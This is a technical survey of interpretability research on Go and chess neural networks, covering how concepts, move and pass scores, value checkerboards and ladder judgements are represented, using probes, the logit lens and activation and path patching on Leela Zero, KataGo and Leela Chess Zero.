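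The chess and Hex studies both found that concepts become readable during training and at different depths in the network. Chess concepts appeared about 3% of the way through training and Hex concepts about halfway, but these figures don't carry over to other runs because the length of each run was arbitrary. Playing strength is a better scale for comparing runs than the share of training completed.

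A concept may not have a fixed depth either. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied an eight-layer network that imitates human players at any chosen rating. Litman removed its attention components one at a time and measured how much each affected the score of a move. When the chosen rating rose from 700 to 2,500, the average depth of the components that mattered for a knight's double attack on king and queen increased by 0.88 layers, although the weights stayed the same. This network learned from human games and is not convolutional, but the result is a reason to report the conditions under which a concept appeared at a given layer.

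### Concepts that accompany something simpler

Suppose a concept is present in 80% of positions where the player to move is ahead in material and in 20% of the others. If a network represents only who is ahead, a probe for the concept will still be right 80% of the time. That accuracy scores 0.6 on McGrath and colleagues' scale, where guessing scores 0. Balancing the classes does not help, because the positive examples still come mostly from positions where the player is ahead.

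The problem is worse on a grid of layers and training steps, because when the network learns to recognise who is ahead, the score for every concept that correlates with material rises at the same time and in the same layers. This might partly explain why so many chess concepts appeared at around 32,000 steps.

The stage of the game can also mislead a probe. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a layer-by-layer study of a Leela Chess Zero transformer, notes that many of Stockfish's scores are zero because the relevant pieces are gone. A probe for the quality of the bishops can therefore gain accuracy by detecting whether any bishops are left. In Go, the number of stones can mislead a probe in a similar way. A researcher can compute separate grids for the number of stones and the expected winner, and compare positions with and without the concept that have the same number of stones and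 the same expected winner.

### Human positions and self-play positions

McGrath and colleagues used the same human positions for every checkpoint, so any change in the scores must come from the network. But an early checkpoint has trained on nearly random games, which contain nothing like a grandmaster's position. Its low score may mean that it lacks the concept, or only that it cannot yet apply the concept to such unfamiliar positions.

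Using each checkpoint's own games creates the opposite problem, because the positions change along with the network. 361points' *Patterns And Their Evolution Over Time In Leela-Zero Training Games* counted shapes in games played by successive versions of the network. One of the most frequent shapes, in which one player invades a corner beneath the other's stone, was extremely rare in the first third of the versions and then became common. A probe for this shape would have few examples from early games and many from later ones, so its score could rise even if the network's representation stayed the same.

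Some labels depend on what the agent itself does, so they have to be regenerated as it trains. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such labels to study an agent that solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The researchers collected new data and trained new probes at each checkpoint. In Go, "White will save this group" is a label of this kind, but "White can save this group" is not.

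A third set of positions can test whether a concept can still be found in positions unlike those of familiar games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) provides 240 positions with expert labels for six concepts, taken from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces. Positions from Go games with random opening moves could serve the same purpose.

### What a study of Go would need

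No study published since 2024 appears to have probed a Go network both by layer and by checkpoint. Tomlin and colleagues compared layers, but only in two fully trained networks. Liu and Wang use sample games to illustrate what QZero learned and do not probe its activations. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which tests a language model on Go terms, still cites the 2022 studies for this kind of work and notes that a model may be unable to apply a concept that a probe can detect.

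Plaat describes how AlphaGo Zero preferred five different corner sequences in turn as its training progressed. This provides some behavioural evidence, comparable to that from chess openings, but it does not show what changed inside the network.

KataGo's public checkpoints are easy to put in order because the network names include the number of training steps, as *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) explains. They are harder to use for tracing when a concept appears, because the public runs change network size or start from an already strong player. Training several small networks from scratch on a 9-by-9 board would avoid both problems and show which results depend on chance. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) did something similar with small chessboards in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* and published their code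 for groups without much computing power.

On a full-sized board, storing every activation of a 40-block Leela Zero network for 100,000 positions, at four bytes per activation, would take about 1.5 terabytes per checkpoint. If the labels apply to individual points, storing the 256 activations in each layer at one point per position would take about 4 gigabytes.

The labels should include concepts that require information to travel different distances, such as atari and ladders with distant breakers. Information in Leela Zero needs nine blocks to cross the board, compared with three for a chessboard, so distance alone could explain a gradual rise in a concept's score over the first nine blocks. Separate grids for near and distant breakers would show this effect, since the score for distant breakers should start to rise later.

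AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late in training. This may be because a network can learn life and death from small, simple cases first, but a long ladder offers few partial successes to learn from. If so, a network should learn to read short ladders well before long ones.

Finally, the study should give the probe and the policy the same boards, in pairs that differ only by a ladder breaker. Suppose the probe is wrong on 10 boards out of 100 and the policy on 25. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 2.5 boards. If the policy were wrong on all 10 boards that the probe got wrong, failures to represent the ladder would probably explain some of the bad moves. On the other 15 boards where the policy was wrong, the probe could read the right information from the network, but the network would still choose the wrong move.

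## Reading moves, passing, value and territory directly from channels and weights

A probe has to be trained, and it may pick up information that the network never uses. The network's own policy and value heads already read out moves and evaluations, and Leela Zero's heads are small enough to analyse by hand. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du's study at Redwood Research, does this for Leela Zero's 40-block network. It shows where the network represents its scores for moves and for passing, and its prediction of the winner.

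### Feeding earlier blocks into the policy head

The policy head normally receives the output of the last block. Since every block's output has the same format, a researcher can feed the head the output of an earlier block instead. This method, which comes from research on language models, is called the logit lens, after the logits, the scores that the head converts into probabilities. If *y*ₙ is the output of block *n* and *H* stands for the policy head up to its scores, the lens computes

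$$p_n = \mathrm{softmax}\big(H(y_n)\big)$$

where softmax is the step that turns scores into probabilities.

In Leela Zero, the lens shows exactly what the network would output if all the later blocks added nothing. Each block ends with a rectifier, so *y*ₙ contains no negative numbers, and further rectifiers would leave it unchanged. The lens needs no labels or training, but it can only show moves.

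Du numbers the blocks from 0 and calls them layers. On the two boards shown in the study, the shape of the position is recognisable from layer 0. By layer 10, the highest-scoring points are roughly the moves the network ends up preferring. The rest of the output is still noisy, and it doesn't look much like the final policy until after layer 30.

To measure the trend, Du took 50 random boards from real games and computed the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each layer's output and the final policy *p*:

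$$D(p \,\|\, p_n) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_n(a)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, but it can stay large long after the best move ranks first. Suppose the final policy gives one move 80% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 361 options. A layer that gave every option the same probability would have a divergence of 4.2. A layer that ranked the right move first, but gave it only 5%, would still have a divergence of 1.9. So the network can find the likely moves at layer 10 and match the final policy only after layer 30.

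Nine blocks are enough for information to cross the board, so layer 8 is the first at which every point can reflect the whole position. Likely moves stand out soon afterwards, though this may be a coincidence. A poor output from an early layer doesn't show that the network lacks the information at that stage, because that information could be in channels that the policy head hardly uses.

Du's results are consistent with the blocks gradually refining a guess. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applied the logit lens to a chess transformer and found a less orderly progression. The ranking of moves barely correlated with the final ranking until the last few layers. Playing strength rose only from 993 to 1,082 Elo between layers 5 and 10, then reached 2,268 at the end. Middle layers also solved some puzzles that the full network got wrong. The researchers collected 8,648 such puzzles, compared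 with 23,601 that met the same selection criteria and that the full network solved. In 97.0% of the failures, the network's value head rated the position after the correct move higher. A move that stands out at layer 10 of a Go network may therefore be better than the one the network finally plays, and Du's averages over 50 boards would not reveal such cases.

### Why a channel keeps its meaning

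Residual connections help explain why the logit lens works on Leela Zero. Each of the network's 40 blocks adds its 166th output to the 166th channel it received, and likewise for every other channel, so a block anywhere in the network can raise a move's score by adding to the channels that the policy head uses at the end. In a network without residual connections, nothing links channel 166 in one layer to channel 166 in the next. One could shuffle the channels of any layer, rearrange the next layer's weights to match, and get the same output. In Leela Zero, the same shuffle would have to apply to all 40 blocks.

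Du describes the result as a preferred basis. Information about a point on the board mostly stays at that point, and information in a channel mostly stays in that channel. Some channels hold the positions of one player's stones throughout the network.

Channel 166 holds move preferences. Du identified it from its large weights in the policy head, then looked at its activations in earlier layers. Even at layer 0, it is active only on empty points. Du treated these activations as scores, fitted one scaling factor per layer over 50 boards, and computed their divergence from the final policy. Channel 166 was closer to the policy than the average of all the channels, scaled the same way.

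The early resemblance can't reflect much judgement about the position, because at layer 0 information has travelled at most three points. Even a map of the empty points resembles the policy a little, since nearly all legal moves are on empty points. On a board with 150 stones, spreading the probability evenly over the 211 empty points, instead of all 361, lowers the divergence by ln(361/211) ≈ 0.54. That map would be a stricter baseline than the average channel.

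Most channels keep their role for many layers, but some change it partway through. A block can clear a channel just by adding large negative numbers, which the rectifier turns into zeros. Later blocks can then use the channel for something else. A channel's contents at layer 39 are therefore only a hint about its contents at layer 15.

### Passing and the top edge

Each move on the board has an obvious place in a 19-by-19 grid, but passing doesn't. Du worked backwards through the policy head to find where the network stores the score for passing.

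Both of the grids that the head computes from the 256 channels look like the final policy, but one of them, called *f* here, is shifted down by one row. The other, *g*, lines up with the board. The fully connected layer that follows does little more than move the shifted grid back up and add the two together. With *r* for the row, counted from the top, and *c* for the column, the scores are roughly

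$$s(r,c) \approx \alpha\, g(r,c) + \beta\, f(r+1,c), \qquad s(\text{pass}) \approx \sum_{c} w_c\, f(1,c)$$

where α, β and the *w* are weights. The top row of *f* is therefore free, and the head computes the score for passing mainly from there. Shifting the rest down keeps moves on the board's first line from interfering with it. The cost is that *f* has no room for the bottom row of the board, so scores for moves there depend on *g* alone.

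Channel 166 contributes most to the grid *g*, and channel 24 to the grid *f*. In the last layer, channel 24 looks like channel 166 moved down by one row. A 3×3 convolution can produce this shift with a nonzero weight for the point directly above and zeros for the other eight. Other channels with positive weights also highlight good moves, while those with negative weights mark illegal moves.

Du doesn't know how the network computes whether passing is a good move, or how the result reaches the top edge. Players move at the edges less often than in the interior, so the edges are a reasonable place to store information about the whole position. However, players move in the corners even less often, and the network doesn't use them for this.

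The weights for passing have a second, weaker component, which draws on the aligned grid *g*, with the largest contribution from the third row from the bottom. Good moves in that row should therefore make passing more likely, although the two are unrelated in Go. To test this, Du composed an artificial position with the best moves in that row, along with three rotated or reflected versions of it. All four boards are equivalent under the rules of Go.

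The network gave nearly the same probabilities to the corresponding moves on all four boards. But its probability of passing was two to three times as high on the board with the good moves in the third row from the bottom, as Du had predicted. If passing was unlikely on all four boards, the network's score for passing was 0.7 to 1.1 higher on that board.

Nobody would have thought to look for this quirk from watching the program play, so it is good evidence that Du read the weights correctly. But the test used only one set of four boards, and a random guess would have picked the right one a quarter of the time. The size of the difference makes luck less likely, and testing more sets of boards would settle the question with little extra work.

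### The value head's two checkerboards

Du again started from the output for the value head. Only 55 of the 256 numbers in the head's last step affect the evaluation, with 6 raising it and 49 lowering it. The other 201 all have weights below one ten-millionth.

Du then plotted how each point of the head's single grid contributes to these 55 numbers. Every plot shows a checkerboard pattern, and the pattern for the numbers that raise the evaluation is offset by one column from the pattern for those that lower it. Activity at one point therefore tends to count in favour of the player to move, and activity at the next point against. This explains why the activations of many channels in the network form checkerboards.

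The rectifiers remove negative numbers, so the network can't store "losing" as a negative value and needs separate places to represent winning and losing. But it could have used the left and right halves of the board, or two edges, and Du has no explanation for the checkerboards. Unwanted checkerboards are also common in image networks, where researchers trace them to convolutions that skip points and to certain kinds of pooling, but Leela Zero has neither.

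The value head is also harder to trace back than the policy head, because its grid draws on many channels and no single one dominates. Du doesn't report a prediction on new boards comparable to the one for passing. The weights do contain the checkerboards, but nobody has shown what the network gains from them.

Just before its evaluation, Leela Zero computes a single grid with one number per point. High numbers at neighbouring points in this grid push the evaluation in opposite directions, so a high number can't simply mean that the player to move controls that point. If Leela Zero has a map of territory, it is probably somewhere else.

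### Does a network form a map of territory?

The best example of such a map comes from a network trained on human games rather than by self-play. David Wu trained this small network to predict moves in 2017, before KataGo. Its policy head pooled 16 channels over the whole board, and Wu plotted their activations just before the pooling. One channel was active in areas controlled by the player to move, and another in areas controlled by the opponent. In a later, larger network of the same kind, one channel roughly mapped both sides' territory and marked a dead white group as belonging to Black.

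Nobody had trained these networks to predict the winner, the score or the owner of any point. In a comment under Du's article, Wu argues that learning to predict moves already produces what a basic evaluation needs, which helps to explain why AlphaGo Zero gained so much from using one network for both. The averages of the two channels in the small network would show who is ahead, and Wu suspects that the network used them to choose between safe and risky moves.

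That use is a guess. Wu had better evidence for another of the 16 channels, which was active at ko fights. When a valuable ko was on the board, the network suggested threats too far away for convolutions alone to easily carry the information there. It did not suggest these threats without the ko. Wu reports no such change in behaviour for the territory channels.

KataGo, by contrast, is trained to output such a map. For each point, the ownership output that Wu describes takes a weighted sum of the value head's numbers at that point and squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. Because this step uses no information from neighbouring points, the blocks before the heads must compute which groups live and where the borders run. Examining a KataGo network trained without the ownership and score targets, like the one in Wu's two-day comparison, could show whether a self-play network forms such a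 map without being trained to.

KataGo's ownership map is accurate enough for other researchers to use it as a measuring tool. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) add a stone on a random empty point and record how the predicted ownership of every group and contested area changes. They treat two areas as linked if their ownership tends to shift together or in opposite directions. They also checked the map against Leela Zero to make sure it reflects the game rather than KataGo's habits. But Leela Zero has no ownership output, so agreement between the two programs is not evidence that any of Leela Zero's channels contains a map.

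There is no evidence from Leela Zero's activations on whether it tracks territory. Du left territory counting for future work. For ELF OpenGo, which has a similar design, the only evidence is a weak probe result from Tomlin and colleagues for the word "territory". Wu expects that Leela Zero tracks territory, but in a form that accounts for uncertainty.

Du suggests testing this on finished positions in which moving a few stones changes the winner. If the network counts exactly, reducing Black's total from 185 points to 184 should flip its evaluation from a nearly certain win for Black to a nearly certain loss. If it only adds up rough estimates for each area, the evaluation should stay close to zero on both boards.

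### How precisely KataGo counts

Ownership predictions can look convincing at each point and still give the wrong winner, because the predicted margin on the board is the sum of 361 values. If each value were off by 0.05 and the errors were independent, the total would typically be off by √361 × 0.05 = 0.95 points. If all the errors favoured the same player, the total would be off by about 18 points, which is more than the winning margin in many games.

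Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested the program on endgames where half a point decides the result. They started from 22 puzzles in a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in each puzzle and, with perfect play on both sides, wins by exactly half a point. Most of the board is settled and the remaining areas don't affect one another, so an exact solver can analyse each area separately and combine the results, even when the solution is more than 60 moves long.

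Husna and Müller also used a modified version of each puzzle, in which safe stones clearly separate the areas. They added two larger sets of easier positions. One set follows perfect play through nine of the modified puzzles, and the other consists of parts of a single puzzle, C.11. They tested a small KataGo network with 6 blocks of 96 channels and a large one, b18c384nbt. The table shows how often each network chose an optimal move, averaged over five runs.

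| Positions | Number | Small network | Small, 100-visit search | Large network | Large, 100-visit search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified puzzles | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of C.11 | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The scores in the last two rows are high partly because many of the positions have between four and ten winning moves. The puzzles have only one or two, and the large network without search got about 40% of them wrong, although it is far stronger than any human player when it searches.

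More search did not reliably help. The large network's success rate rose at first and then fell as the visit limit increased towards 102,400. In one original puzzle, K1 is the only winning move. Even with more than 200,000 visits, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed below 40% for every move, and nearly all the later visits went to a losing one. In the modified C.11, KataGo rated the losing moves about as highly as the winning ones, and a long search abandoned a winning move that a shorter search had found. Search relies on the network's evaluations, which provide little guidance if they don't distinguish a half-point win from a half-point loss.

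KataGo was also better at finding a winning move than at finding the most valuable one. In 345 positions from parts of C.11 where one kind of move was clearly worth the most, the large network without search always chose a winning move, but chose a most valuable one only 72.8% of the time. Husna and Müller found that it did worst on long corridors of similar value, where it often chose a simple capture worth slightly less. In matches against the solver, with 500 visits per move, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the games from the perfect-game positions.

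These results concern moves and winning chances. Husna and Müller did not compare the ownership map or the predicted score with the solver's results, so the errors could come from the map or from a later step. The puzzles are also unusual. Few real games end with so many separate areas of nearly equal value, and training rarely corrects mistakes in such positions. KataGo estimates territory well enough to win games, but not exactly.

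### Pictures and predictions

The 40 blocks of Leela Zero's network produce 10,240 grids of activations for every position, so many that a researcher looking for a map of territory will find something that resembles one. Suppose a grid unrelated to territory has a 1% chance of looking like a territory map on a given board. About 102 grids would then match by chance on the first board. If the boards were independent, about one of those would also match on a second board, and there would be only a 1% chance that any grid matched on all three.

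Du ran into this problem with some of Leela Zero's channels, which seemed to play out a ladder move by move. Her experiments showed that they had no effect on the network's judgement of the ladder. The evidence for channel 166 is stronger because she found it through the policy head's weights before looking at its activations across layers. The evidence for the passing result is stronger still because it predicted an output on boards chosen for the test.

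No one has run such a test on Wu's territory channels or on anything in Leela Zero. A researcher could choose a candidate channel on one set of boards, fix its scale and sign, and then measure it on new ones. The new boards should include dead groups, because a channel that only marks which colour has more stones nearby would look like territory almost everywhere else. Each dead group could also appear on a second board, where one extra stone gives it a second eye. If the channel represents territory, its values across the whole group should change sign between the two boards.

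## Tracing cause and effect: how a network judges ladders

Researchers have come closer to showing how a Go network uses what it represents for ladders than for any other concept. On the small board in the first section, whether Black should play C6 depends on the distant point G3. A researcher can add a white stone at G3, change nothing else on the board, and trace the effect through the network.

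The same property makes ladders hard to learn. Convolutions are good at recognising local shapes, and here the local shape doesn't contain the answer.

### Ladder mistakes during training

Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on ladders throughout its training. They took 100 games with ladders from a server where Go programs play each other and picked out the decisive position from each. Rotated and reflected copies brought the total to 800 test positions. They measured how often the program, with its search switched on, made a ladder mistake.

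The mistake rate never settled. It generally fell while the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, stayed the same. But Tian and colleagues twice cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value, and after a cut the program typically got worse at ladders before it recovered. A researcher who compared checkpoints from before and just after a cut could wrongly conclude that networks lose the concept as they get stronger.

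Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. Search has trouble with ladders because, even if each correct move has a high probability, the probability of choosing all of them in a long sequence is low (Facebook AI Research, 2019). Suppose 90% of the simulations that reach each position go on to the correct move. Of 1,600 simulations, at most 68 would follow a ladder for 30 moves, and about three would follow it for 60. With 6,400 simulations, about 12 would follow it for 60 moves.

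Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks "lack the right inductive bias" for ladders and memorise specific situations instead. Facebook AI Research adds that each extra length of ladder probably needs extra training. Both are guesses based on the program's moves, which depend on the search as well as the network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for blaming convolution, since adding attention layers raised accuracy on ladders from 59% to 80%.

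### Seven networks on two boards

The Go player xela tested how seven Leela Zero networks judged ladders before and after search. In the first test position, White can capture a stone with a ladder that starts at G4. In the second, black stones near the opposite corner break the ladder, so G4 is a mistake. The table shows the probability that each network gave G4 before any search, and whether it still chose G4 in the second position after 2,000 simulations.

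| Network | Blocks | G4, working ladder | G4, broken ladder | Starts the broken ladder after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZ-45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | No |
| LZ-57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | No |
| LZ-91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | No |
| LZ-116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | Yes |
| LZ-157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | Yes |
| LZ-173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | Yes |
| LZ-258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | No |

Only the 40-block network distinguished the two boards without search. Five of the other six gave G4 a slightly higher probability on the board where it was a mistake.

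After the search, the three middle-sized networks did worse than the small ones, although they are stronger players. With the small networks, the search ran hundreds of simulations on G4 and then favored another move. LZ-116 gave Black's attempt to escape a probability of only 6%, so the search tried it 34 times. It followed the ladder for a few steps to a position that the network rated at 79% for White, but did not reach the breaker.

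xela concludes that 20 blocks aren't quite enough to assess the whole board. Distance can't be the reason, though. The stones that break the ladder are 12 and 13 points from G4, and six blocks cover 13. The later networks also had more training, so the test doesn't show whether LZ-258 succeeded because of its size.

It also doesn't show that LZ-258 reads ladders in general. The stones in the other corners changed too, so the network may only have learned that this ladder is bad when Black holds the opposite corner. Uberdude, another player in the thread, suggested moving the breaker one point at a time until it no longer breaks the ladder, to see how sharply the network responds.

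A third player, ez4u, found a blind spot in a later network, LZ-266. White started the working ladder, and Black replied with a ladder breaker on the far side of the board. White had to deal with the threat, but the network chose a move that failed to do so. In 1.3 million simulations of the position after that move, the search tried Black's escape three times. Once ez4u played the escape on the board, White's estimated winning chances dropped within 2,000 simulations. A 15-block KataGo network, which receives ladder information as input, handled the same situation in 252 simulations.

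### Replacing activations

These tests show what the networks do, but not which activations carry the information about the breaker. Activation patching can find them. In Du's study of the 40-block Leela Zero network, it works as follows:

1. Compose two boards with the same ladder, one of which also has a breaker.
2. Run the network on both and save the activations.
3. Run it again on the board without the breaker. At a chosen place, such as one channel in one layer, replace the activations with those from the board with the breaker.
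4. Let the network compute everything after that place as usual.
5. Measure how far the probability of the ladder move has fallen.

Let *p*₀ be the probability of the ladder move on the board without a breaker, *p*₁ its probability with a breaker, and *p*′ its probability after the replacement. The recovery is

$$R = \frac{\ln p' - \ln p_0}{\ln p_1 - \ln p_0}$$

The recovery is 0 if the replacement changes nothing, and 1 if it lowers the probability of the ladder move as much as a real breaker does. It is negative if the replacement makes the ladder move more likely. Replacing every activation in a layer would give a recovery of 1, so a high recovery is more interesting when the replacement is small.

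Du generated 50 pairs of boards, varying the ladder's position, its starting length and the position of the breaker. On every board, Black was the attacker and had the next move, and the ladder ran from the upper right to the lower left. The average log-probability of the ladder move was −0.925 without a breaker (a probability of 39.7%) and −3.375 with one (3.4%), so the network clearly responds to the breaker.

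Du first replaced each of the 256 channels in every layer. The effect was below 1% for 104 channels, but the other 152 were still too many to explain one by one.

### Following one path at a time

Ordinary patching also changes everything that later blocks compute from the replaced activations. A large effect may therefore come from the chosen block itself or from the later blocks that use its output, and path patching separates these two sources.

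In a residual network, a signal can pass through each block or skip it, so three blocks provide 2³ = 8 paths from input to output. Suppose the first block adds 1 to a channel when there is a breaker and 0 when there isn't, and the second block adds −2 times that amount to the same channel. On the board without a breaker, replacing the first block's contribution with the one from the breaker board changes the final value by 1 − 2 = −1. Path patching would separate this into a direct effect of +1 and an effect of −2 through the second block.

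This method needs a network in which every block simply adds something to its input. Leela Zero's rectifier after each addition gets in the way, so Du rewrote the block as

$$y = x + G(x), \qquad G(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x+F(x)\big) - x$$

where *F* is what the block's convolutions compute, as before. The output is exactly the same. Wherever the rectifier has no effect, *G* equals *F*.

To measure the direct effect of layer 3, for example, the researcher runs the network on the board without a breaker and leaves the activations of all later layers unchanged. Just before the policy head, the researcher subtracts layer 3's original contribution from the total and adds its contribution from the board with a breaker.

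By this measure, the layers before layer 10 had almost no direct effect on the ladder move. The effect then grew towards the end of the network, although layers 17 and 24 contributed nothing and some late layers had the opposite effect. Researchers have seen similar opposing effects in language models, and one interpretation, which Du leaves open, is that they keep the network from being overconfident.

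The indirect effects were different. The first five or so layers had a very large influence through the layers after them. These early layers seem to prepare information about the breaker, which many later layers then use.

### Channel 118

Most of this information passes through a single channel. Du replaced channel 118 in layers 0 to 4, a total of 5 × 361 = 1,805 numbers out of about 3.7 million in the 40 blocks, and recovered 79.9% of the difference. The average log-probability therefore moved to

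−0.925 + 0.799 × (−3.375 + 0.925) ≈ −2.88,

which corresponds to a probability of about 5.6%. The next best channel, 244, recovered 15.7%.

| Activations replaced in layers 0–4 | Recovery | Average log-probability | Probability of the ladder move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −0.925 | 39.7% |
| Channel 244 | 15.7% | −1.31 | 27.0% |
| Channel 118 | 79.9% | −2.88 | 5.6% |
| All channels | 100% | −3.375 | 3.4% |

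The percentages depend on the use of logarithms. In plain probabilities, channel 118 would account for 94% of the fall and channel 244 for 35%, a total of 129%. The ranking is the same either way, and the gap between the two channels is large.

The recoveries also can't simply be added. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) warns that replacing one place at a time generally can't reveal how two places interact. In 171 of 185 runs on language models, a predicted interaction was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when both places were replaced at once. Channels 118 and 244 may carry some of the same information, in which case replacing both would recover less than 95.6%. One more run on each pair of boards, with both channels replaced, would settle this.

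Channel 118 also responds early, with drastically different activations on the two boards by layer 4. On Du's example board, the breaker is so far away that it cannot affect the ladder move in fewer than four layers. Du concludes that the network computes whether the ladder move is good about as early as possible.

### What channel 118 leaves unexplained

Du moved one of the black stones so that there was no longer a ladder on the board. The policy changed completely, but channel 118 looked almost the same. The channel therefore does not detect ladders, and Du calls it a breaker indicator. Some other part of the network has to detect that a ladder is starting, but Du did not design the experiment to find it.

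The judgement may also be incomplete at layer 4. Du replaced the channel's whole 19-by-19 grid, including the points around the breaker itself. If the channel at that stage only marked a white stone that later layers still had to connect with the ladder, replacing it could have the same effect. Replacing only the points around the start of the ladder would help settle this. If the recovery stayed near 80%, the information would already have reached those points by layer 4.

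How the channel gets its contents is mostly unknown. Du applied path patching repeatedly and found 154 layer-channel combinations that help produce them: 41 in layer 0, 58 in layer 1, 37 in layer 2 and 18 in layer 3. Together they recovered only 31.5% of the difference, about two fifths of what channel 118 recovered. That would lower the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 18%. Du did not try to find the full circuit. The network has 10,240 such combinations, and a list of thousands would explain little. By comparison, the language model in which researchers had found the largest circuit at the time has 156 components.

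The result covers one of four directions, and the network has separate mechanisms for the other three. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver H, who worked on the ladder experiments with Du, found that each of those three seems to have a similar indicator at a similarly early stage.

The ladders also had only two starting lengths, because the network judged shorter and longer ones much less accurately. Du suggests that long ladders are rare in training because strong players seldom play them out. This fits Facebook's guess that the network has to learn each length separately, at least for recognising the ladder. The network seems to rely less on memorisation for detecting breakers, since one channel responded to them in many positions.

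Every breaker in the experiment was a single white stone, but in real games several stones may combine to break a ladder. The boards in each pair also differ by one stone, so part of the measured difference could come from having an extra white stone anywhere nearby. A third version of each board, with the stone the same distance away but off the ladder's path, would provide a baseline.

### Playing the ladder out or scanning the diagonal

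A network could judge a ladder in a single pass in two ways. It could look ahead, with activations that represent White's next extension, Black's next atari and so on. Or it could detect a pattern, such as a white stone on the diagonal along which the ladder would run, without representing any moves.

Go players proposed a pattern detector of this kind years before Du's study. In *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, MikeKyle asked whether a program that can't predict the end of a ladder would start one as a gamble when it was losing. moha replied that a deep enough network could do better by finding the closest stone on the ladder's diagonal and the closest on the neighbouring diagonal, then comparing their colours and distances. A few programmers had already successfully added such scans to their programs by hand.

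Convolutions are well suited to tracing a ladder's path. A 3-by-3 convolution whose only nonzero weight is in a corner copies a number one point diagonally. Repeating this step carries the number marking a white stone back along the diagonal towards the start of the ladder, and a black stone on the way could cancel it. The process works the same way whether or not there is a ladder to be played.

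Du's control with the displaced black stone favours the diagonal scan, since a network playing out a ladder should stop when there is no ladder. The timing also favours the scan. The breaker on Du's example board is about eight points from the ladder move, a distance the ladder takes about 32 moves to cover. By the end of layer 4, the network has performed 11 convolutions. To play the ladder out, it would have to compute about three moves per convolution, whereas copying a mark along the diagonal takes only one convolution per point.

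This argument applies only to the early layers. The full network has 81 convolutions before the heads, enough to compute a long ladder even if each convolution handled only one move. How the later layers contribute to the decision is mostly unexplained.

A convolutional network can learn to plan, at least in a simpler setting. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied one that solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The network has no opponent and did not learn by self-play. It passes its activations through the same layers several times per move. It has channels for each direction, and a high number at a square means a box there will later move in that direction. The convolutions between these channels extend a planned path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers,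 which spread back along the path and erase its last steps, so a different route can replace them.

When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels' activations for box movements to indicate a different action, the network took that action in 86.3% of attempts. Clearing the stored contents of 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 41.3%, while clearing the 37 channels outside the plan lowered it by only 10.5%. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle after they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4.

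Activity that spreads point by point across a board can reflect either planning or just scanning. Two experiments on Leela Zero could help distinguish them.

One test is to move the ladder breaker one point further along the diagonal and measure how much later in the network it starts to affect the ladder judgement. The delay would be one convolution (half a block) if the network scans the diagonal, but four convolutions (two blocks) if it plays out the four extra moves at one move per convolution.

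The other test is to compose boards on which the closest-stone rule gives the wrong answer, for instance because two stones along the path affect each other. An ordinary ladder-reading program could supply the correct labels. If the network made the same mistakes as the rule, it would be using something like the rule. If it judged these boards correctly, a simple scan could not fully explain its judgments.

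### Future moves in a chess transformer

The strongest evidence for look-ahead in a network trained for a two-player game comes from a chess transformer, not a convolutional network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a 15-layer transformer from Leela Chess Zero without its search. The transformer had learned from searches guided by an earlier network.

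They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the knight never goes there.

To test this by patching, Jenner and colleagues needed a slightly altered version of each puzzle. They generated many small changes, such as adding or moving one piece, and kept those that strongly affected the network's choice but hardly changed the weaker network's. This excludes changes that can be detected with a simple rule of thumb. A Go researcher could choose ladder boards the same way, with LZ-173 as the weaker network and LZ-258 as the stronger one.

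They then replaced the activations of one square in one layer at a time. In layer 10, replacing those at the third move's destination, h4 in the example, lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. This would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. By comparison, the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an average effect of 0.55.

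The researchers also found an attention component that often carries information from the destination of the third move back to the destination of the first. One number, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, controls this transfer. Setting it to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, while setting the component's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

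The result from Jenner and colleagues goes further than Du's ladder experiment because the important activations belong to a particular future move. But the network may follow only one line of play, and they did not test whether it compares several, as a search would. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) later traced "reasoning pathways" through a Leela Chess Zero network and described its reasoning as parallel.

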